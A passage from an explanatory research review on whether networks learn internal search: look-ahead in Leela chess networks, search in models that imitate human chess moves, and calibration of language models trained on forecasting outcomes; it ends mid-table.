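Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. If the third move is a rook move, "rook heads" can carry information from the square where the rook lands to the squares it would then attack. In 60% of the puzzles where the line continued beyond the third move, blocking this flow had an effect at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

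Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. Given the first move, the probe identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not calculating the sequence of moves itself.

These results show that in some hard positions the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, which is look-ahead. How often it does this in ordinary positions is unknown, because the puzzles came from a narrow selection. The route through L12H12 is less general than the other findings. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing that one connection had less effect than removing all the others.

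### From one line to several

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. A probe still found some information about the seventh move, the player's fourth, but its accuracy was low. The fifth move had a clear effect on the network's choice in some types of puzzle and almost none in others.

Part of the mechanism seems to work at several depths. The attention head L12H12 responds most strongly when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player's next move goes to a different square. Cruz found signs that the head responds to this pattern at moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. This reuse makes it less likely that the network has memorized separate tactics for each depth, but Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

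Searching means comparing several lines of play, not just following one. Suppose a player has two candidate moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The table gives the player's chance of winning.

| Candidate | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | If the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A network that follows only the first reply to each move chooses A. A full search also considers the second reply, scores each move by the reply that is worse for the player, and chooses B. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with an obvious reply, so following a single line was often enough, and they did not test whether the network compares lines. They and Cruz both found little sign that the opponent's reply directly affects the network's choice when that reply lands on a square of its own. But Cruz's probes found information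 about the replies, so the network may use them less directly.

Cruz did find evidence that the network considers more than one of the player's own moves. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disrupting what it had stored about the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other. This suggests that a move's score depends on what can follow it. It doesn't show that the network compares the two lines at an earlier stage. The probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability even without such a comparison.

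A newer Leela network seems to evaluate its candidate moves mostly separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke its computation into small features, such as "this square is within reach of my bishop". They found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by 67% on average, but those in the other move's set by only 2%. One of their case studies also reproduced the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported.

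Whether this counts as internal search depends on how strictly one defines the term. The network scores its options and favours the highest, but so does an image classifier choosing between "cat" and "dog", and few people would call that a search. Leela comes closer because a move's score depends partly on its consequences several moves later. However, we lack evidence that it compares different replies by the opponent, as a tree search does at every level. Vendrov's prediction therefore still stands if "search" means evaluating many lines of play, but a network made up only of rules about the current position would not show these effects.

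### Solutions that disappear in the final layer

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network follows the results of its look-ahead. They adapted the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and took the move from the policy head. Playing strength increased with depth, from a rating of 993 after the sixth layer to 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 for the whole network.

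The intermediate answers show that an earlier layer sometimes solves a puzzle but the network's final output is a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the rest of the solution when given the first move. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

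The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68%, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one, which neither captures a piece nor gives check. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. The network still solves 63% of the puzzles just before the last step of the final layer, so most of the change happens in that step.

#### Look-ahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test a simple explanation, that look-ahead fails in these positions and an earlier layer finds the right move only by luck. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

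They also tested whether the correct intermediate answer depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the solution first. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 30% of them, compared with 10% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in another head as well raised the figure to 44%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes. In the remaining puzzles, a heuristic may have found the solution without look-ahead.

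In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head also gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move the network chose. Each of these evaluations takes a separate forward pass on a new board. On average, the value head gives a 22% chance of winning on the puzzle position itself and 76% after the right move.

You would get about 22% by averaging the value head's estimates over the moves the policy head might play. But Leela's training games use the tree search, which nearly always finds the solution in these positions. A game from such a position would therefore usually continue with the winning move, and an accurate forecast of its result should be well above 22%. So the outcome predictor misses the win too, even though the same network contains information about the winning line.

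#### Why training would keep the override

When the network drops these moves, it departs from the search it learned to predict. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search with its original training settings, and it gave the solution 93% of its visits on average and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The training target would have been the solution, although these positions probably never came up in training.

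They also measured how well the second-to-last layer and the final output predicted the search's visits. The next table gives the average log loss, converted to bits.

| Puzzles | Number | Second-to-last layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 8,648 | 2.48 | 3.21 |
| Solved | 23,601 | 1.48 | 0.75 |

The final layer increases the loss by 0.73 bits on forgotten puzzles and reduces it by the same amount on solved ones. Because there are more solved puzzles, it reduces the average loss over both groups by about a third of a bit. This comparison somewhat overstates the layer's benefit, since a puzzle counts as solved only if the final output is right. But the layer also adds about 600 rating points in ordinary games. These gains would explain why gradient descent keeps the layer even though it sometimes discards a correct answer.

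Sandmann and colleagues think that the final layer applies a learned preference for safe play. They measured how each layer's chosen moves affected features such as the safety of the player's king and the opponent's threats. The moves from early and middle layers tended to be attacking, while those from later layers were increasingly safe. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, they steered the network by adding a fixed change to its internal numbers as it ran. Reducing how much the opponent's threats influenced its choice of move, just before the final layer, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the settings.

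On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved, raising the success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Steering in random directions helped much less. But with the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles. That fits the safety explanation, although how the network implements the preference is still unclear.

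Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. In one position, the queen could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When they removed one of the player's own pawns that was unrelated to the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 92%. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

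Look-ahead therefore seems to be one of several influences on Leela's choice of move. A heuristic that is right in most positions can outweigh it, and training won't correct this as long as the exceptions are rare. A forecasting model could likewise work out how a purchasing manager would respond to a tariff but still give the usual 90% chance of renewal. Its forecasts would then look like those of a model without search.

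Leela's hand-written search corrects most of these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues let it evaluate up to eight positions, it chose the right first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles. This rose to 92% with up to 128 positions and 99% with up to 2,048.

### Learning from Stockfish

A second line of research trains networks on the judgments of Stockfish, which is generally considered the strongest chess program. Stockfish also uses a tree search, but its network is small enough to evaluate far more positions than Leela's can. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to label positions from 10 million human games, producing about 15 billion values for individual moves. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values from the board alone. To play, the program chooses the move with the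 highest predicted value. "Amortized" means that most of the computation happens during training, so each later decision takes little computation.

Ruoss and colleagues' largest networks solved hard puzzles and played at a high level. They also succeeded on positions absent from training, which ruled out memorization. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation, but they suggest that closing the remaining gap may take a different architecture or better training instead of a larger network. The networks' ratings also depend on their opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that the same network was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament against other programs.

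Unlike Leela, this network was trained on only one target, the value that a search gives to a move, so training on game results could not explain any look-ahead it learned. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well it played, not how it worked internally, and as with the Neural Equilibrium Solver, we can't infer the method from accuracy alone. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela in design and strength and so might look ahead too, but they did not test this.

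Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a network to predict a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. Visit counts are only a noisy guide to which move will win when no search follows, and a network playing alone reaches different positions from those in its training games. They trained a strong Leela network further by having it play itself without search and rewarding good results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength had stayed the same or improved slightly.

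The gains came mostly from puzzles in which the original network had ranked the solution second or third. Training recovered no solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues trained a network only on puzzles. It improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games, which supports the idea that preferring safe moves helps in ordinary play.

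Other researchers have added look-ahead deliberately. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) combines a transformer with a shallow search, six moves deep counting both sides, and reports an estimated rating of 2593. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) has a network generate possible future play by diffusion, a process of gradual refinement, and shows it solving puzzles that an ordinary transformer gets wrong. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, a language model learns to write out a search tree before it chooses a move. All three suggest that an ordinary forward pass misses some of the benefits of look-ahead. They are weaker evidence on whether a network would learn to look ahead by itself, because the designers built it into the method or the training data.

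### Which target produced the look-ahead?

Leela shows that look-ahead can arise in a network that learns by prediction, but not which kind of prediction is responsible. The policy head, which predicts the search, and the value head, which predicts the game's result, share all 15 layers, called the trunk. Errors in both predictions change the trunk's parameters during training. Jenner and colleagues found all their look-ahead mechanisms in the trunk.

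Either target could reward look-ahead, because knowing that a sacrifice leads to checkmate helps to predict both which move the search will visit most and who will win. The experiments measured the effect of look-ahead on the policy head's choice of move, so they show that this head uses look-ahead, but not that its target caused the network to learn it. The network might have learned to represent future moves because this helps to forecast results, and the policy head might then have used those representations.

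The training targets, visit counts and game results, also depend on each other. The search uses the value head's forecasts to decide which moves to visit more, so even a network trained only on visit counts would learn indirectly from outcome predictions. The results, in turn, come from games in which the search chose the moves.

Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), both cited by Sandmann and colleagues, also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Those networks learned from rewards for their actions rather than by prediction, so we can't tell from them whether a search target or an outcome target is more likely to produce look-ahead.

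Researchers could run a cleaner test by training two networks of the same size on the same Leela games, one to predict only the visit counts and the other only the results. They could then examine both with patching and probes. If the network trained on results also represented the winning line and used it in its forecasts, predicting outcomes would be enough to produce look-ahead, at least in games where a search chose the moves.

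## Does predicting human moves call for the same look-ahead?

Leela's network learned from the choices of a search engine and the results of its games. A chess network can also learn from people, which changes the prediction target but not the game. Lichess publishes its users' games with each player's rating, so researchers can train a network much like Leela's to predict the next move of a player of a given strength.

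*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine networks, called Maia, that predict human chess moves. Each was trained on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band. The bands range from 1100 to 1900, and the average Lichess player is rated about 1500. The best Maia network predicted the exact move a person played 52.9% of the time, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela and 41% for Stockfish. Maia predicts each move in one forward pass. When its designers added a small tree search that explored ten positions, accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points.

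A year later, Jacob, Wu and colleagues added a tree search to three of the same networks and found that accuracy rose (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, 2021).

### Search that stays close to human play

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried to predict chess players' moves with 15 versions of the Stockfish engine, which looked between one and 15 moves ahead. Looking five moves ahead gave worse predictions than looking one move ahead, and the deepest versions did best for players of almost every strength, including beginners. Weak players evidently make different mistakes from a program that stops calculating early, so a model that simulated them with a shortened search would get many of their moves wrong.

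Jacob and colleagues instead let the search run but penalised it for departing from human play. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Let τ(a) be the probability that the human-trained network gives to move a, Q(a) the value that the search finds for the move, and π(a) the final probability. The program chooses π to maximise

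Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

The first sum is the expected value of the move. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when π and τ are the same, and λ sets how much it costs. The best π(a) is proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

So a high value raises a move's probability, but a move that people almost never play needs a very high value to become likely. Jacob and colleagues use this form for Diplomacy. For chess, they rely on an earlier proof that the rule Leela's search uses to choose which move to explore next already applies a similar penalty, which gets stronger as the rule's constant c increases.

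Suppose the human-trained network assigns 80% probability to a quiet move and 20% to a winning sacrifice, while the search values them at 0.1 and 0.5. The next table shows the forecast at several penalties and its expected log loss in bits for two groups. Club players play the sacrifice 20% of the time, matching the network's probability. Experts play it 90% of the time, a rate the network does not predict without search.

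| Penalty (λ) | Forecast for the sacrifice | Log loss, club players | Log loss, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20% | 0.72 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 3.12 | 0.48 |

With a weak penalty, the program predicts the moves of someone who calculates well, which is right for the experts but badly wrong for the club players. Both findings about Maia can therefore be true. Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier drop in accuracy to search settings taken from a standard engine, which is built to win. Their own results, from searching 50 positions per move, follow the same pattern. The next table gives the percentage of human moves each version predicted.

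| Players' rating | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

The best setting adds 0.2 points for the weakest group, barely more than the margin of error, and 1.1 points for the strongest. The strongest group also does best with a weaker penalty. In Go, search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. In Diplomacy, adding search produced much stronger play than imitation alone but predicted human moves no more accurately.

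In chess and Go, the programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it. Search can make a program both a better model of people and a much stronger player because plain imitation plays worse than strong players do. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the Maia network for players rated 1900 is hundreds of points weaker than the people it imitates.

### Stronger players, larger gains

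Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, found a similar gap with Allie, a transformer trained on 91 million Lichess games. Allie predicts both which move a person would play and how long they would think about it, and its search explores more positions when the predicted thinking time is longer. Search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the improvement came on moves by players rated 2300 or higher.

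Search affected Allie's game results much more than its accuracy at predicting moves. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. It was weaker without search partly because it picked moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, which sometimes produces a blunder. But a version that always played its most probable move still performed at only 2260. One bad move can lose a game, so a flaw that hardly affects prediction accuracy can greatly affect who wins.

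Later networks improved without adding search. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine Maia networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Its accuracy averaged 53.25%. They list the lack of search as a limitation and say that the best players remain hard to model because of the depth of their moves. The largest version of Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, reached 57.1% on Allie's test with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Its lead over earlier models grows with the players' ratings. It might have learned to look further ahead or just to recognise more patterns, but we can't tell which from its accuracy.

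In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) measured how much search can still improve Maia-3's predictions. Maia-3 lists its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small extra network uses the evaluations to adjust the probabilities. To separate the effect of search from that of extra training, Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000.

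Most of this benefit came from positions where the player's move matched Stockfish's first choice. When Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player found Stockfish's first choice, the evaluations reduced the loss by 41%. When the player chose another move, the evaluations increased the loss by about 4%. Even for the world's best players, then, a search helps predict the move only as evidence about what the player will see.

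The final version of Carlson's model improved on Maia-3 by 22% for players above 3000 and by less than 1% for those between 2500 and 2800. This gap overstates the effect of player strength, because most positions in the lower group lacked Stockfish's evaluations. The slower games of players rated 2700–2800 did include them, and the improvement in those games was 6.8%, although Maia-3 had not trained on games at that speed. Maia-3's training data also included few games by players above 2600, and the model uses its rating input unreliably above that rating, so the search may partly make up for missing data.

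Go gives a cleaner comparison because Carlson had search results for players of every strength. The search results changed the prediction loss by about 0.1% or less for strong amateurs, but reduced it by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and 2.2% for those in 2025. The earlier professionals had not yet studied with superhuman programs, so the similarity of the two figures suggests that the search captures the professionals' own calculation.

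These gains show for which players a better internal search could still improve predictions. They don't measure selection pressure toward search, because that requires comparing models with equal computing time, and Stockfish does far more calculation than fits into a forward pass.

### Turning up the rating

With Maia-3, an experimenter can change the rating of the player being predicted while keeping the board and every parameter fixed, and study how the network's computation changes with player strength. The network represents each rating as a weighted average of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of zero and one for 5000. A rating of 700 puts 86% of the weight on the zero list and 14% on the 5000 list, while a rating of 2500 weights them equally.

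Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with a version of Maia-3 that has eight layers of 16 attention heads. The main test used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, so that the opponent has to save the king and loses the queen. For each position, Litman removed the output of one head at a time and recorded how much the fork's score changed, in either direction. The average layer number, weighted by these changes, is the "causal center of mass":

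centre = Σ (layer × change) / Σ change.

Suppose removing heads changes the score by a total of 2 in layer two, 1 in layer five and 1 in layer seven. The centre is (4 + 5 + 7)/4 = 4. If the changes in layers five and seven double, the centre moves to (4 + 10 + 14)/6 ≈ 4.7, even though the change in layer two stays the same.

When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper with each 100-point increase. The fork was the network's first choice at every rating in the positions measured, so these shifts don't simply reflect a change of move. The logit lens also showed the fork's score nearing its final value in later layers at higher ratings.

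The change is similar to the one in the numerical example. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout, while two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. One of these later heads seems to connect squares that are a knight's move apart, especially where a fork is possible.

Litman's control experiments show that Maia-3 relies more on later layers across many kinds of moves when it predicts a stronger player. Quiet moves with no immediate threat depended on later layers as the rating rose. So did blunders that give away a piece, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, although the network assigned them less and less probability. The shift therefore doesn't establish that Maia-3 looks further ahead for stronger players, although people do plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

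Litman made a more direct comparison using puzzles, calculating for each one how much further the solution's centre moved than the centre of the network's best other move. The excess was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the extra depth came from following longer lines of play, it should have grown with the length of the solution. The excess was close to zero for sacrifices, although sacrifices were common in the puzzles that revealed look-ahead in Leela.

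The rating ranges don't match well either. Litman's step-by-step figures show that more than half of the change for each kind of fork occurred between ratings of 700 and 1200, but adding a search to Allie improved its predictions only from 2300 upward. Much of the deepening may therefore reflect the difference between missing a fork and recognising one, and recognising a fork takes little look-ahead.

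Removing a head also shows whether it affects a move's score, but not what it calculates. Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) examined a head, in a smaller version of Maia-3, whose distinctive role is to suppress aimless knight moves. A head like this could suppress those moves without working out what would follow.

### Predicting mistakes without losing the answer

A network that predicts a weak player's mistake may still contain the information needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating. This is partly because Maia-2's first stage processes the board without the ratings, which enter only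 in the model's last two blocks.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal numbers into moves. With the rating input below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only at the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the lowest, so most of the information needed to choose the best moves was present whatever rating of player Maia-2 was imitating.

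However, each concept had its own output layer, trained only on positions where that concept mattered. Each layer could therefore learn a rule such as "deal with the threat to the queen", and it usually did worse than the original on positions about other concepts. The concepts also all describe the current board, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network computes a combination several moves long and then doesn't use it when predicting a beginner's move.

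Maia-2 can predict correctly by dropping a good answer, which was an error in Leela's forgotten puzzles, because weak players miss good moves. For a model trained on people of mixed ability, the most efficient approach may be to do much of the same analysis for everyone and learn how far each group will fall short of it.

### Testing an imitator for look-ahead

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of look-ahead in a network that predicts human moves. Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to future work, and Monroe and colleagues say it will take deeper analysis to explain how their design supports planning. The patching experiments that Jenner and colleagues ran on Leela should also work on Maia-3, which shares Leela's square-by-square design.

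An experimenter could choose puzzles that strong players solve and weak players fail, perturb Maia-3's activations at the square where the third move lands, and compare the effect when the model predicts players rated 700 and 2500. If the perturbation changed the predictions only at 2500, Maia-3 would be using look-ahead only for strong players. A probe could then test whether the activations at 700 also encode the third move. If they do, the network would be computing the combination for weak players too, but not using it to predict their moves.

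The evidence on human imitation so far comes mostly from measuring how accurately models predict moves. It suggests that search helps more when the player being predicted also searches well. A model gains more from knowing the usual mistakes when it predicts a weak player, while for a strong player it gains from calculating ahead, as long as it also learns which results the player is likely to find.

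How strongly training rewards the calculation depends on how many of the moves in the data come from experts, just as the reward for simulating the purchasing manager depended on how often policy changed.

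## What do language models learn when they are trained on real-world outcomes?

A chess network can train on a record of every move, but a model that forecasts elections or court cases usually has only news reports and, eventually, a result. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on such results, using questions taken from newspapers and prediction markets. *Future-as-Label*, described earlier, is one of these projects.

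### From a resolved question to a training step

The developers usually know how each event turned out, but they give the model only news from before a cut-off date. The event must also be more recent than the model's original training data, because that data might otherwise contain the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with cut-off dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and tested it on forecasts dated February 2025 or later.

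The model writes several attempts at each question, each ending in a probability that a proper scoring rule grades. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward across these attempts from each attempt's reward. It then makes the whole text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at forecasting whether a bill will pass, giving probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is minus the Brier score. If the bill passes, the average reward is −0.155 and the 0.9 attempt receives −0.01, which is 0.145 above average. If the bill fails, the same attempt is 0.355 below average. Its reasoning is identical in both cases, so one result is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was good. Training needs many questions for the luck to average out.

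The questions must also not give away their answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used a language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles, and over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Removing these leaks and other faults left about 52,000 questions. Training on the unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

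### Results on new events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort forecasts into groups by probability and average the gaps between each group's forecasts and how often its events happened. They call this average the expected calibration error.

Turtel and colleagues tested *Future-as-Label* on 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts by the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239. An untrained model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

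Chandak and colleagues asked their model open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, so it had to name an answer as well as give a probability. The model, OpenForecaster, has eight billion parameters. On 302 new questions, it had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

In both of these studies, the developers supplied the news articles. Other groups let the model search the web, which retrieves documents rather than comparing options as internal search does. Web search can make internal search unnecessary. For example, if a model finds a report that a party will oppose a bill, it doesn't have to work out what the party will decide.

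In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a live stream of questions. Each evening the models searched the web and made forecasts for the next day, and a day later the system looked up the results and updated the models. Over eight days of training, their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Some questions, such as one about the highest temperature in Dallas, had nothing to do with anyone's choices.

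Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for articles, read them, run Python code and forecast the same event on several dates. On 230 test events from March to May 2026, the trained model chose the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Training with only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. These scores are higher than the other Brier scores because they add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 2.

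Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 in the main test, and by 30–40% across several versions of the experiment. The model also tried fewer web searches per attempt, down from 3.8 to 2.25, because it repeated fewer searches that had returned nothing useful.

Searching less doesn't always improve forecasts. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, in which the articles are fixed in advance. When they let this model do its own research, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score was somewhat worse, at 0.765.

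### Markets are still ahead

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares its models' forecasts with the Polymarket price at the time of each forecast. On 1,265 questions, the best system had a Brier score of 0.190, which was better than OpenAI's o1 at 0.202 but much worse than the market at 0.151. It still returned over 10% in simulated trading, with almost all of the profit coming from questions where the price was between 40% and 60%. Its forecasts therefore contained some information that the price lacked.

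Afifi and colleagues used harder questions, leaving out those where the market price was below 10% or above 90%. On 265 test questions, their trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other leading models. But always answering 50% would have scored slightly better still, at 0.25, and the market scored 0.189.

The models in that test could not see the market price. When they could, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest effect of training that Afifi and colleagues measured. On these questions, copying the price improved scores far more than learning from outcomes did. FutureWorld did not block prediction-market websites, so its models may partly have learned to look up the crowd's forecast.

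There is less evidence here on human forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from summer 2024 in which superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.096. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast of the general public. Models have improved since then, and none of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

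### Forecasts near 0 and 1

Training on outcomes can produce extreme forecasts. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. In one case, the model's reasoning described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000.

The main cause seems to be that standard GRPO, after subtracting the group's average reward, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division favours overconfidence. The four attempts at forecasting the bill illustrate why. The next table gives each attempt's reward relative to the group average, then the average over both results if the bill has a 70% chance of passing.

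| Forecast | Bill passes | Bill fails | Average | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 | +0.33 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 | −0.73 |

The correct forecast of 0.7 gains the most without the division, but the overconfident 0.9 gains slightly more with it. In most attempts, the model forecast that the bill would probably pass, so the rewards are more spread out if it fails. The division therefore multiplies the 0.9 attempt's gain by nearly eight if the bill passes, but its penalty by only about four if the bill fails. This effect grows as the model becomes more confident.

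Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on artificial events with known probabilities. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to the highest available probability for every event above 50% and to the lowest for every event below 50%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. Removing the division also reduced the calibration error of a language model predicting the results of gene experiments from 0.29 to 0.04. In experiments by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, removing it cut the share of extreme forecasts from 39.3% to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues proved that when a question has more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme, while the model chose the right outcome about as often as before.

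Lee, Yang and colleagues argue that extreme forecasts probably mean that a model isn't searching for evidence and reasoning properly. Outcome rewards do have a weakness in forecasting, because a model can earn a high reward by being overconfident and lucky, whereas in mathematics it is hard to reach the right answer without sound reasoning. But extreme forecasts are poor evidence of how a model reasons, since removing one division operation gets rid of most of them.

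Training can also make forecasts too cautious. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) found that models trained on outcomes came to answer 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes and had more success training on market prices. In a note added in 2026, Levy says that the outcome experiments also used the division, which weakens their evidence against training on outcomes.

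When Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster using only the Brier score as a reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A correct guess with 5% confidence would have earned only about a tenth of the maximum reward, so training did little to encourage the model to come up with possible answers. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the "Unknown" replies to about 4%.

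### What the gains consist of

A model can become better calibrated without learning anything about individual events. A model that always answers with the base rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

A rough calculation suggests that better calibration could account for most of the Brier score improvement in *Future-as-Label*. The part of a Brier score that comes from poor calibration is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so it is at least about the square of the calibration error. For the untrained model, that is 0.218², or 0.047. Adjusting the model's probabilities once the outcomes were known, with no new reasoning, could therefore have produced at least about 70% of the 0.068 improvement. This estimate is imprecise because the observed frequencies are noisy with only 293 questions.

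OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on standard tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, where the answers don't depend on anyone's future choices. So part of what it learned must be a general skill at estimating how likely its answers are to be right.

OpenForecaster and AlphaBet also named the right outcome more often, so their gains aren't only in calibration. Ye and colleagues tested how much of AlphaBet's improvement came from finding better articles and how much came from making better forecasts from them. They saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, then had each model forecast from both sets without doing any new research. The table gives the Brier scores.

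| Forecasting model | No articles | Original model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
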